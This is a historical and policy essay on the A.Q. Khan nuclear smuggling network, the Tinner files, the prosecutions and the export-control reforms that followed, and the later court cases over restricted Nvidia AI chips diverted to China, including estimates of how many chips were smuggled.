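| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme | Five and a half years, less time in custody (2008) |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | Helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme | 50 months, already served (2012) |
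| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | Helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme | 41 months, already served (2012) |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme | 24 months, suspended (2012) |

Prosecutors granted some of the leniency in exchange for testimony. South African prosecutors dropped the case against Meyer days after his arrest because they needed him to explain what he had built and for whom. His evidence helped their case against Wisser and Geiges, who then had good reason to plead guilty. Malaysia had no law under which it could charge Tahir, and held him under an internal security act that allowed detention without trial. As of early 2005 it had not let the IAEA question him.

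Prosecutors also had to assemble evidence from several countries. A German court might need a Malaysian factory's records and a South African's testimony to show what a man living in Switzerland had known. Albright and Hinderstein report that some prosecutors did not know what foreign investigators had already learned about citizens of the prosecutors' own countries. Early publicity about the BBC China may have tipped off members of the network, some of whom are suspected of destroying critical evidence.

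Secrecy also made prosecution difficult, because a spy agency can act on a tip without revealing its source, but a defendant is entitled to test the evidence against him. Lerch's first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006 because the prosecution had not given the defence all the relevant documents. A Stuttgart court convicted him in 2008, after he agreed to a deal.

The Tinner case shows most clearly how the needs of spies and prosecutors can conflict. In 2007 the Swiss government ordered the investigators' files destroyed. The files included electronic designs for nuclear weapons, and the government said it could not risk such material reaching terrorists or other states. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2011) argues that the CIA had other reasons for wanting the files gone. According to confidential documents, the agency had paid the Tinners huge sums, and Swiss authorities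 were planning to prosecute six CIA officers for recruiting them and illegally searching their homes and offices.

These motives are compatible, because the designs were dangerous and the files were embarrassing. Whatever the motive, prosecutors had lost much of their evidence against men who could say they had been working for the United States. Urs and Marco Tinner had spent years in custody awaiting trial, longer than many convicted smugglers spend in prison, and the 2012 plea bargain gave them sentences they had already served.

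### What governments changed

President George W. Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003, five months before the seizure. Its members promise to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. It has no headquarters or budget of its own and gives its members no new legal powers.

American officials soon cited the BBC China interdiction as proof that the PSI worked. But John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation when it took place, told the journalist Wade Boese that the operation was "separate" and had grown out of earlier efforts to track Khan. A foreign official confirmed this, according to *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese, 2005). By then the State Department was conceding that other efforts had contributed.

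The PSI's record is hard to judge. In May 2005 Condoleezza Rice, Powell's successor, claimed 11 successful operations in nine months but gave almost no details. The agreements Washington negotiated alongside the PSI, which speed up permission to board and search suspect ships, are more concrete. The first few covered Panama and Liberia, the two countries with the most foreign ships on their registers. Cirincione and Williams (2005) argue in *Putting PSI into Perspective* that the initiative was a useful extension of export controls but that its supporters had oversold it.

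The Proliferation Security Initiative grew from a small group to about 60 countries by 2005 and 90 a few years later. David Wurmser, who had helped to design it, came to regret this expansion, complaining in The New York Sun's *Anti-WMD Program’s Architect Questions Its Effectiveness* that some of the new members were helping the black market as well as policing it. But the initiative would have been of little use against a network like Khan's if it had left out the countries smugglers pass through.

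Boarding agreements help only when someone knows which ship to stop. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 to make the goods harder to buy and move. It requires all states to have effective export controls. Pakistan passed a law that September with penalties of up to 14 years in prison and a fine of 5 million rupees, then about $86,500. Lin notes that Pakistan's foreign minister said the law would not apply to Khan or his colleagues. Earlier Pakistani rules had automatically exempted agencies under the defence ministry, though Khan does not seem to have needed the exemption.

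The two countries that had served as the network's hub and workshop took longer. The United Arab Emirates passed its first federal law on strategic exports in 2007. It covers re-exports and goods in transit, the trade that had made Dubai useful to Tahir. In 2010 the authorities said they had closed about 40 firms suspected of breaching sanctions on Iran or trading in dual-use goods. This suggests they had begun to enforce the rules, although smugglers can easily replace a shell company.

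Malaysia's parliament passed its Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, more than six years after the seizure. Companies now need a licence to export listed goods or ship them through Malaysia to another country. The act also regulates brokers, so prosecutors could consider charges against anyone who arranged a deal there as Tahir did.

Salisbury finds no network quite like Khan's in the two decades after the seizure. The new laws may have helped, but so did the loss of Khan and of Libya, the only customer that wanted to buy a whole plant. Iran and North Korea had learned to build their own centrifuges, but they kept buying parts and materials abroad illicitly, using methods Khan had developed for Pakistan in the 1970s.

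## 2004–2012: the designs found as computer files, and what buyers could make of them

Once Libya's centrifuges were in the United States, inspectors could check them against what Libya said it had bought. The designs were harder to account for, because the network had put much of its technical information into computer files. Libya handed over several versions of its centrifuge drawings on electronic media. The IAEA compared the versions to work out where they had come from and when.

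The IAEA returned to the problem in its 2008 report on Libya, warning that electronic information was easier to use and pass on. The agency was more disturbed by the files on weapon design than by those on centrifuges. Members of the network had held substantial information on how to make a nuclear weapon, some of it more recent than a related document that inspectors had found in Iran. That autumn, Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, was still telling governments that such files existed on the black market, according to an American cable published by Scoop.

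### The files in Switzerland

In November 2004, Swiss police searched the homes of the Tinners, the engineers who had supplied Libya's programme. They seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted computer files (Albright 2008, *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*), about as much as two CDs can hold. Prosecutors asked the IAEA to assess the technical material, and in spring 2006 its experts found plans for nuclear weapons.

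The fullest public account of what happened next is *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. Witnesses told the committee that the weapon plans came to 30 or 40 files, or a little over 200 printed pages. American officials who visited Bern in September 2006 said that Khan had arranged for the plans, which came from Pakistan's own weapons programme, to be digitised, and that the Tinners had brought copies to Switzerland.

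Albright added that some of the designs were for smaller and more sophisticated warheads than the one in Libya's documents, which China had tested in 1966. He thought they would have been ideal for Iran and North Korea, since both were struggling to make a warhead small enough for their missiles. But in 2005 he and Hinderstein had written that the Chinese design would already fit on those countries' missiles. The newer designs would still have been valuable, though perhaps less decisive than his 2008 paper suggests.

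Pakistan denied that the designs were its own. Its foreign ministry said in June 2008 that no foreigner had access to Pakistan's nuclear designs, and Khan told a Zurich newspaper that neither he nor Pakistan had anything to do with what was on the Tinners' computers, according to Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*. Albright writes that Pakistani officials were privately shocked when the IAEA told them of the find, because they realised the designs had to come from their arsenal. When Albright's paper appeared, the IAEA would neither confirm nor deny a second design, according to The Spokesman-Review.

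The Swiss inquiry has since left no serious doubt that the Tinners held weapon plans, but nobody has shown that they sold any of the newer ones. Albright asked why smugglers would have had the designs unless they had sold them or meant to. His suspicion is reasonable, but he also gives a reason to doubt that the network offered them freely. He argues that the Chinese design suited Khan's business because it had no obvious link to Pakistan. A newer Pakistani design would have led straight back to Khan.

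### Why the Swiss destroyed their evidence

The United States suggested that Switzerland give the plans to one of the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, and offered to store them itself while letting Swiss prosecutors use them. The Swiss justice minister did not take up the offer, and the cabinet never considered it. On 14 November 2007, the cabinet ordered the destruction of everything seized from the Tinners, including business records.

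The justice ministry argued that Switzerland was breaking the treaty simply by holding weapon designs. Sorting the weapon plans from the other papers would take time and expose the plans to more experts, who might still miss some. The Americans had also warned that leaving the enrichment files intact would be dangerous. The public explanation was that the files might reach terrorists. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* quotes a diplomat who was unimpressed by this, saying the Swiss "can guard a few CDs" if they could protect billions in numbered bank accounts.

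The parliamentary committee found the order disproportionate. The cabinet had not examined the risk until 16 months after the justice ministry learned of the plans, and there had been no serious security alert in that time. The committee also saw no compelling reason in international law to keep the plans out of a criminal trial.

The order also put leads to the rest of the network at risk. When IAEA experts inspected the material in December 2007, they found new information about the network's business dealings and asked the Swiss to keep the less sensitive papers longer. The cabinet agreed to a short delay. Officials destroyed most of the evidence in late February 2008 and the last 20 or so binders on 6 June. The magistrate preparing the case could read those binders beforehand but copy from them only by hand.

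The loss of evidence contributed to the light sentences of 2012. According to Ackermann, who chronicled the affair for a Swiss political yearbook, the court accepted the Tinners' plea bargain because an ordinary trial would very probably have ended in dismissal or acquittal.

### Copies that nobody could count

In December 2008, copies of some of the destroyed papers turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive. They included 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. The cabinet wanted to destroy these as well, but the investigating authorities wanted to use them. In July 2009, cantonal police with a court order raided the federal criminal police in Bern and took a safe containing the key to the documents, DW reported. The government replied that the court order had no effect.

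The cabinet eventually agreed to wait until the verdicts were final. According to its press release *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (Conseil fédéral, 2013), officials then destroyed the copies in front of IAEA representatives, except for a few enrichment documents that they gave to the agency. The cabinet added that none of the documents it had ordered destroyed remained in Switzerland. It could not give the same assurance about other countries, and it had already been wrong once about its own prosecutors' archive.

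The Tinners had kept their files too. In October 2006, almost two years after the first search, Swiss officials realised that the family still had the originals of the data the police had seized. They searched again, but Friedrich Tinner had been free since January and had had nine months to copy or hide them.

American agents had also copied all the family's electronic data during a search in June 2003, according to the Swiss justice minister. Albright writes that the Tinners apparently never told the CIA about the weapon designs. Both accounts could be true if the agents copied encrypted files they could not yet read.

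Friendly governments probably could not recover other copies. Crail reports that the advanced design was said to be on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received it, and asked how the authorities could recover the designs without knowing who had them.

Investigators would have needed a complete list of everyone who had ever held the files to certify that they had recovered every copy. Someone can copy a file, like a set of model weights, without removing the original or leaving a record. Khan and the Tinners were most likely to know who had copies, but Pakistan would not let foreign investigators question Khan, and the Tinners refused to tell the Swiss where the designs were.

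The Swiss government made the search even harder. In June 2008 the magistrate asked the federal criminal police to help him obtain copies of the destroyed papers. The head of the Federal Office of Police told them to refuse, arguing that the cabinet's order implicitly ruled out recovering copies. But an unknown copy abroad was more dangerous than one in a guarded room in Bern.

### What Libya made of its documents

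Libya's experience is the best evidence that documents alone can be worth little. In the mid- to late 1980s it acquired two boxes of microfiches with detailed designs for four nuclear facilities, including a small plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Engineers who had worked on the designs told the IAEA they knew the project was secret and meant for a hot, dry climate, but did not know who the client was. The set lacked the most sensitive parts, and inspectors found no sign that Libya had built or bought anything for any of the facilities.

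Libya could not have used the warhead documents either. Inspectors who visited military workshops and research institutes concluded that the country could not have made the components.

Libya had much more help with centrifuges. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they never produced a machine that ran. The network delivered 20 assembled P-1s in 1997, and Libya reported its first successful test of a single P-1 in October 2000. Its technicians then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. In April 2002, before they had finished any, Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

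Libya barely unpacked much of its later equipment, but this is weaker evidence of incompetence than it seems. The P-2 parts began to arrive in large quantities only in December 2002, a year before Libya gave up its programme, and they came without rotors, so nobody could have assembled a working P-2 from them. Libya took three years to get one ready-made P-1 running, which is stronger evidence that its technicians lacked skill.

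### Four buyers compared

| Country | What it received | Its own engineers and industry | Time to a working plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Urenco designs and supplier contacts, Khan's own experience, imported parts and some Chinese help | Scientists trained in the West, but too little industry to make the parts | About 9 years (1975–1984) |
| Iran | Drawings and sample parts in 1987; parts for 500 P-1s and P-2 drawings in the mid-1990s | Three researchers at first, by its own account; later a large programme | About 19 years (1987–2006) |
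| Libya | P-1s, P-2 parts without rotors, UF6, a machine shop and warhead documents | Few specialists and little suitable industry | Never |
| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges, drawings and coaching | Already able to build reactors and missiles | At most about 13 years (around 1997–2010) |

These times are only roughly comparable. Pakistan's ends when Kahuta became fully operational. Iran's ends in April 2006, when it announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade with a cascade of just 164 machines. North Korea's ends when outsiders first saw its plant, which may already have been running for some time.

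Pakistan was the fastest of the four, and the only one to get Khan himself along with the designs. After his years at FDO, he could recognise problems that the drawings did not explain. Even so, Breivik and Toft write that Kahuta ran into technical problems that Pakistan could not solve with purchases. Under political pressure to finish quickly, its engineers put speed before precision, and centrifuges broke down and had to be replaced. Chinese technicians worked there in the early 1980s, but how much they contributed is unknown.

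Pakistan's weapon scientists had teachers too. The warhead documents found in Libya included dated, handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese experts, according to Albright and Hinderstein. Libya received the notes but had nobody to ask when something was unclear.

Khan's associates evidently understood that drawings were not enough. They offered Libya continuing technical help with its plant and arranged training in Spain, and Khan coached the North Koreans.

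Iran had little such help at first. Its researchers could not build a reliable machine from the 1987 drawings. Iran received the P-2 drawings in 1996 but told inspectors that it did no work on them until 2002. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the 500 P-1s from its second purchase could have made only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. But Iran's engineers went on to develop at least ten centrifuge models of their own, and by 2023 Iran had enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium to various levels, according to RUSI.

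North Korea is the hardest case to judge. In 2010 Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited a modern-looking plant there with what appeared to be about 2,000 operating centrifuges. That was roughly a hundred times as many as Khan is thought to have supplied. Outsiders do not know how many earlier machines failed, or how much the North Koreans had worked out before Khan's samples arrived.

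### How much the network mattered

Scholars disagree about what such histories imply for export controls. Alexander Montgomery, in *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer stress that buyers need things a smuggler finds hard to deliver: the tacit knowledge to make the equipment work, and state capacity, a government's ability to organise a long and difficult project. R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that states can develop centrifuges without a supplier, so controls on supply matter less than governments suppose. Albright holds that the network saved its customers years. In 2005 he and Hinderstein wrote that Iran was unlikely to have managed centrifuge enrichment at all without it.

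Libya's experience strongly supports Montgomery and Braut-Hegghammer's argument. Libya could pay for almost everything on offer but still needed three years to run a single P-1. Lack of skill was probably not the only cause of the delay. Libya changed the bodies responsible for its nuclear programme several times between 1986 and 2003, and told inspectors that it had lost many of its records in these reorganisations. Losing them would have made it harder to retain what its technicians had learned. The UN embargo of 1992 also interrupted the work.

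Albright and Hinderstein's estimate that Libya could have assembled its plant in four or five years therefore looks optimistic. It depends on the network solving the rotor problem, or Libya making the rotors itself, and on Libyan technicians learning to run thousands of P-2s much faster than they had learned to run one P-1. Libya's failure shows that buying a plant was no shortcut, but Libya might still have succeeded with more time. It gave up three years after its first P-2s arrived, and Pakistan and Iran had not finished their plants at that stage either.

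A fair test of Kemp's main claim would need countries that tried to build centrifuges alone, and all four of these countries had outside help. Iran's later models and North Korea's large plant fit his view that a determined state can get far with its own engineers, but both countries had already studied Khan's machines and kept buying parts and materials abroad. Controls on those goods could still slow the two countries down, even if they could not stop them.

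Iran is also the main evidence for Albright's view. Starting from a proven design helped its engineers avoid many dead ends and probably saved them years, although they lost some of that time on worn-out parts. Nobody can say how long they would have taken alone. The stronger claim, that Iran would probably have failed without the network, is hard to reconcile with the ten centrifuge models its engineers later developed. They may have learned how to do this from Khan's machines, or they may have been able to succeed without them, but more slowly.

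Drawings alone did not lead to a working plant in any of the four countries. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea succeeded after also obtaining parts, machines or experienced people, and their engineers then spent years making the equipment work. The missing warhead files would therefore be of little use to a government like Gaddafi's, and of even less to a group with no bomb material. They would be most useful to a state that had enriched uranium and capable engineers and lacked only a compact design. By 2012 Iran and North Korea were both close to that position, and investigators still did not know whether either had the files.

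## 2022–2026: how restricted AI chips were diverted to China

Investigators may never learn who copied the Tinners' files. AI chips are easier to track because someone has to buy, pack and ship them. American prosecutors have traced some to China through bank records, packing lists and, in one case, warehouse camera footage.

### What needed a licence

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, and in October 2023 BIS restricted those as well. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule on chips and model weights that would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, but it never enforced the rule, so exporters could still send H100 servers to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. In April 2025 BIS also restricted the H20, a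 weaker chip that Nvidia was selling legally in China. The policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a more capable version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Between then and May 2026, officials reportedly approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, though not all of them were necessarily delivered.

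Chinese companies had strong reasons to want the restricted chips. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training AI models as the best one China could legally import, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Licensed H200 sales later narrowed the gap, but the December 2025 decision did not cover Nvidia's newer B200 and B300.

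Most public information about the smuggling routes comes from U.S. charging documents. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counted 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions by December 2026. Some defendants had pleaded guilty, and in one case a judge had excluded key evidence. Most of these accounts are still only prosecutors' allegations.

### A front company in Florida

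Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their Tampa company, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied chips to the group.

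A front company with an American address can make its purchases look like ordinary domestic trade. In a sale from Alabama to Florida, for example, the seller sees no foreign customer to check.

An honest dealer might have asked why an estate agent wanted AI chips, but Raymond had no reason to if, as prosecutors say, he was part of the conspiracy. His company had a plausible reason to buy electronics, so a check further up the supply chain would have had to look beyond it to its customers.

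According to the indictment, the group exported 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025 and received more than $3.89 million from China. The A100 dates from 2020, so chips well behind the newest still had buyers. Officers stopped two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

### New labels in New Jersey

The best-established facts about Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation based in Houston, come from guilty pleas to smuggling, entered in October 2025 by Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

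According to court documents cited in Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it did no business until October 2024, when he began ordering chips from a supplier in North Carolina. He worked from a vacant office suite with a fake address. In November he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the first purchase, worth $10.8 million. The chips went to Singapore later that month, and then to Hong Kong.

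Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the United States without the right licences. They were exported anyway, and his acknowledgement helped to show that he knew the rules when he broke them.

The relabelling allegation concerns another defendant, Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. According to the complaint against him, intermediaries obtained Nvidia chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist. The export papers described the goods as generic computer parts, and the new labels did not contradict that description.

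An undercover agent watched workers relabel boxes at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. The new labels could have deceived an officer who saw only the finished boxes.

Benlin Yuan ran a Virginia company with a parent company in Beijing. Prosecutors allege that he helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. The buyers may have wanted these inspections because they could hardly sue over faulty smuggled goods. After officers detained some of the equipment, Yuan allegedly discussed what story would get it released.

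On the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, Trump said approved Chinese customers would be able to buy the H200 (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025). The change was no defence for Hsu, who had exported without a licence. But it is harder to present every H200 in China as a grave danger when the government is preparing to license its sale there.

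### False customers in Malaysia and Singapore

The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors say he gave American manufacturers documents naming end users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, exported the servers openly to countries where they were allowed, and then used freight forwarders to send them on to China. He is presumed innocent.

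Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* reports that Lui ordered 27 servers in January 2024 for about $7.614 million, or $282,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* reports that they contained H100s. If each server held the usual eight chips, the order included 216 chips and cost about $35,250 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers, or 8,500 chips. The actual number shipped could be quite different, because Lui allegedly also shipped the older A100.

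A packing list shows these 27 servers leaving the Los Angeles area for Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators wrote to a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. The writer apparently saw little risk in telling him, because the licence requirement was American, not Malaysian.

The payments could also have been a warning. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. A shipping company that pays for the goods is as suspicious as one named as their final destination. But the American manufacturers sold to Earthmade, so they may not have seen who was paying it.

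It is less clear who received the servers. The Los Angeles Times says Lui sold them to the Chinese government, while The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* refers only to buyers in China. Whether the buyer was the government matters for the military argument behind the controls, but Lui would have needed a licence either way.

In another case, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to buy chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand. Clough (2026) reported in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* that a Chinese national in Southern California had admitted a separate conspiracy involving chips worth "tens of millions of dollars".

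### Dummy servers for the inspectors

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and delivered them to the buyer through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors have not named the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips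 to China* says that the buyer was a Thai company and that it delivered the servers to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving them.

The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025. That total is only an upper limit on the value of what went to China, though some newspapers treat it as the value of the smuggled goods. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", but at the price Lui paid, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers containing 14,500 chips. Servers with the newer B200 cost more, so the true number may be lower.

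Super Micro's compliance staff grew suspicious and, as the orders increased, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly also arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for the machines.

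Blocking the account would also have cost the company a lot of money. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the buyer provided about 5 per cent of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025. The senior executive in charge of business development allegedly wanted the sales to continue.

The defendants allegedly hid the missing servers by filling the buyer's warehouses with thousands of nonworking replicas of Super Micro's machines. In an August 2025 audit, the company's staff recorded 2,107 servers, which prosecutors say were replicas.

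Some of the same dummies were ready for a Commerce Department inspection that December. The day before, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them. During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

If this account is right, the inspectors had a list of serial numbers, and the smugglers made sure the stickers matched it. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the smugglers. Even without power, an inspector could have asked why a company that had spent so much on AI servers was keeping thousands of them in boxes. The servers lose value as newer chips come out, so an honest owner would want them running.

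Sun has since pleaded guilty. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026, but Tom's Hardware reported the plea when Liaw's trial was still due to open on 2 November, so Sun probably entered it in October. The agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

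His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the indictment's allegations against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large in Taiwan. Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, says the men deceived it and broke its rules. The audit evidence gives this some support, since the defendants would not have needed dummies if everyone at the company had been involved in the scheme.

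### Charges in Taiwan and Singapore

American prosecutors depend on other governments to reach people like Chang, and some of those governments have begun to bring their own cases. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips per server, that would be 592 chips, more than Janford allegedly exported and of a far newer type.

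In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million that had gone to Malaysia, accusing them of misrepresenting where the machines would end up. Singapore can bring such a charge without its own ban on sending chips to China, because the alleged crime is lying to the supplier.

In November 2026 Singapore charged another executive, a Chinese national, over purchases of 917 servers, while Malaysia was investigating a subsidiary of the cloud company Megaspeed. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls the servers smuggled, but the article says only that the purchases were questionable and that the servers may contain Nvidia chips. If each server held eight, there would be 7,336 chips in total.

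### How many chips got through

Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, choosing a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity. A computer then repeatedly picked a value from each range and calculated the total, which produced a spread of possible totals.

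Their main scenario multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by what each sells. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips online and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for between 38 and 150 vendors, with average sales of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The middle of each range, measured in ratios, is about 75 vendors and 130 chips. That gives:

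75 × 130 × 12 ≈ 117,000 chips a year

Depending on the assumptions, the estimate ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million, and the assumption about sales matters most. In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month. At that rate, seventy vendors would have sold only 14,000 chips in a year, a tenth of the published median.

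Grunewald and Fist used the reported average as the bottom of their range because journalists had also found single orders of 2,000 chips or more. That is reasonable, since a few large dealers could account for most of the trade. But they acknowledge that large orders are more likely to make the news, which would make the typical vendor smaller than the reports suggest. They expect their model to understate the difficulties of smuggling because it focuses on how an operation could succeed.

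In the second scenario, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips directly from manufacturers and divert some of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed between one and ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent. They gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were using this route as well as the first. The Super Micro indictment, which came nine months later, describes a very similar scheme. If its allegations are true, 20 per cent was probably too low, at least by 2025.

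Online listings provide a rough comparison, though they are better evidence that a market existed than of its size. Grunewald and Fist found 57 advertisements for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips on three Chinese websites. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for the others. Applying those averages to every listing gives a total of nearly 100,000 chips. But some of the listings were probably fake, and different sellers may have advertised the same chips. The total is also the number of chips for sale at one time, not the number that crossed the border in a year.

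Grunewald and Fist also make a weaker argument, based on Nvidia's revenue. Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of it in 2024, far more than local companies were likely to need, and they infer that many of the chips were going to China. But that figure records where Nvidia's customers are billed, and Nvidia says it ships almost all of those goods to places outside Singapore. Some may still have reached China, but the number can't be estimated from the revenue figure.

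The paper gives two different levels of confidence that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled. In one passage the evidence "strongly suggests" it, and in another it is only more likely than not. The second statement fits the model better, since the model's range begins at 10,000.

Even 140,000 chips would have supplied only a minority of China's new computing power. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China legally in 2024, and Huawei was producing its own chips. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China added that year, with a median of 10 per cent. Their median estimate for the capacity to run finished models was 6 per cent. Smuggled chips mattered more for training because the legal alternatives were worse at it.

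The criminal cases give a much lower number, which is a minimum rather than an estimate of the total. In the Janford, Hsu, Lui and Super Micro cases, the goods that prosecutors specifically say reached China amount to about 25,000 chips over roughly three years, assuming Lui's price per chip. If everything the Southeast Asian buyer bought from Super Micro went to China, the total would be about 81,000. Most of these claims are unproven, but the cases also leave out smugglers who have not been caught.

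### Why seizures do not measure the flow

| Case | What officials stopped | What reached China | Status of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s | 400 A100s | Alleged |
| Hsu and Hao Global | A shipment of 32 chips; other purchases not completed | About $50 million worth | Smuggling admitted; prosecutors' estimate of what arrived |
| Gong | More than $30 million worth | Unknown | Alleged |
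| Lui | Nothing known | More than $300 million worth | Alleged |
| Super Micro | Nothing known | At least $510 million worth | Conspiracy admitted by Sun; alleged against Liaw and Chang |
| Keelung | Unclear | 74 of 130 servers | Alleged |

The two largest alleged flows, Lui's and Super Micro's, apparently reached China without interruption, and investigators reconstructed them later from records. A count of seized goods alone would have omitted both and made Gong's operation look larger than either.

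The published totals can also exaggerate how much was stopped. Operation Gatekeeper's $160 million covers everything Hsu exported or tried to export. According to Covering Katy News, he paid his supplier $53 million, and about $50 million worth of chips reached China. Much of the remaining $110 million was therefore probably unpaid orders rather than seized chips. The government's separate figure of more than $50 million in seizures includes cash.

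Estimating the size of the whole trade from seizures requires knowing what share of it officers catch. Seizures of $50 million would imply a trade worth $500 million if officers catch a tenth of it, or $5 billion if they catch a hundredth. Nobody knows the share, and it changes when the government hires more investigators or gets a good informer, so a rise in seizures could mean more smuggling or better enforcement.

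The share was probably small when most of these shipments took place. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing limited BIS's investigations inside China. BIS spent about $55 million a year on enforcing all its controls. Smugglers had probably made more than twice that in profit from three deals that newspapers had uncovered.

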